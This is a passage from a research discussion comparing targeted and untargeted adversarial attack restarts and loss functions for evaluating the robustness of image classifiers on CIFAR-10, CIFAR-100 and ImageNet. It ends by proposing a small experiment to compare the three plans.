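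Targeting also works better than untargeted restarts with 100 classes. On two CIFAR-100 networks, nine targeted runs lowered accuracy by 0.59 and 1.33 points more than five untargeted restarts with the DLR loss, though they used 900 steps rather than 500. But the later targets add little. Gao and colleagues found almost every adversarial example by targeting the five most likely classes. On one of the two networks, adding the five DLR restarts to the nine targeted runs lowered accuracy by another 0.20 points. Five targeted and five untargeted runs might therefore do as well as ten targeted runs, but none of these studies tested that split.

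The evidence for using targets is less direct with 1,000 classes. With nine well-chosen targets, MALT was about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet, and MultiTargeted beat restarts at equal compute on three networks from 2019. A second loss may help more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) tuned a smallest-change attack separately for each network and compared three losses. DLR gave the best result on all nine CIFAR-10 networks, but the plain logit margin was best on two of three ImageNet networks. The runs were untargeted, so they don't show whether a second loss would help once the attack has a fixed target. Neither Melis and colleagues nor Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested ImageNet.

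None of these studies compares all three plans at 1,000 steps for any number of classes. A small experiment with 30 runs of 100 steps on each picture would cover all three, and the evaluator could also count the successes of any mixture of them afterwards.
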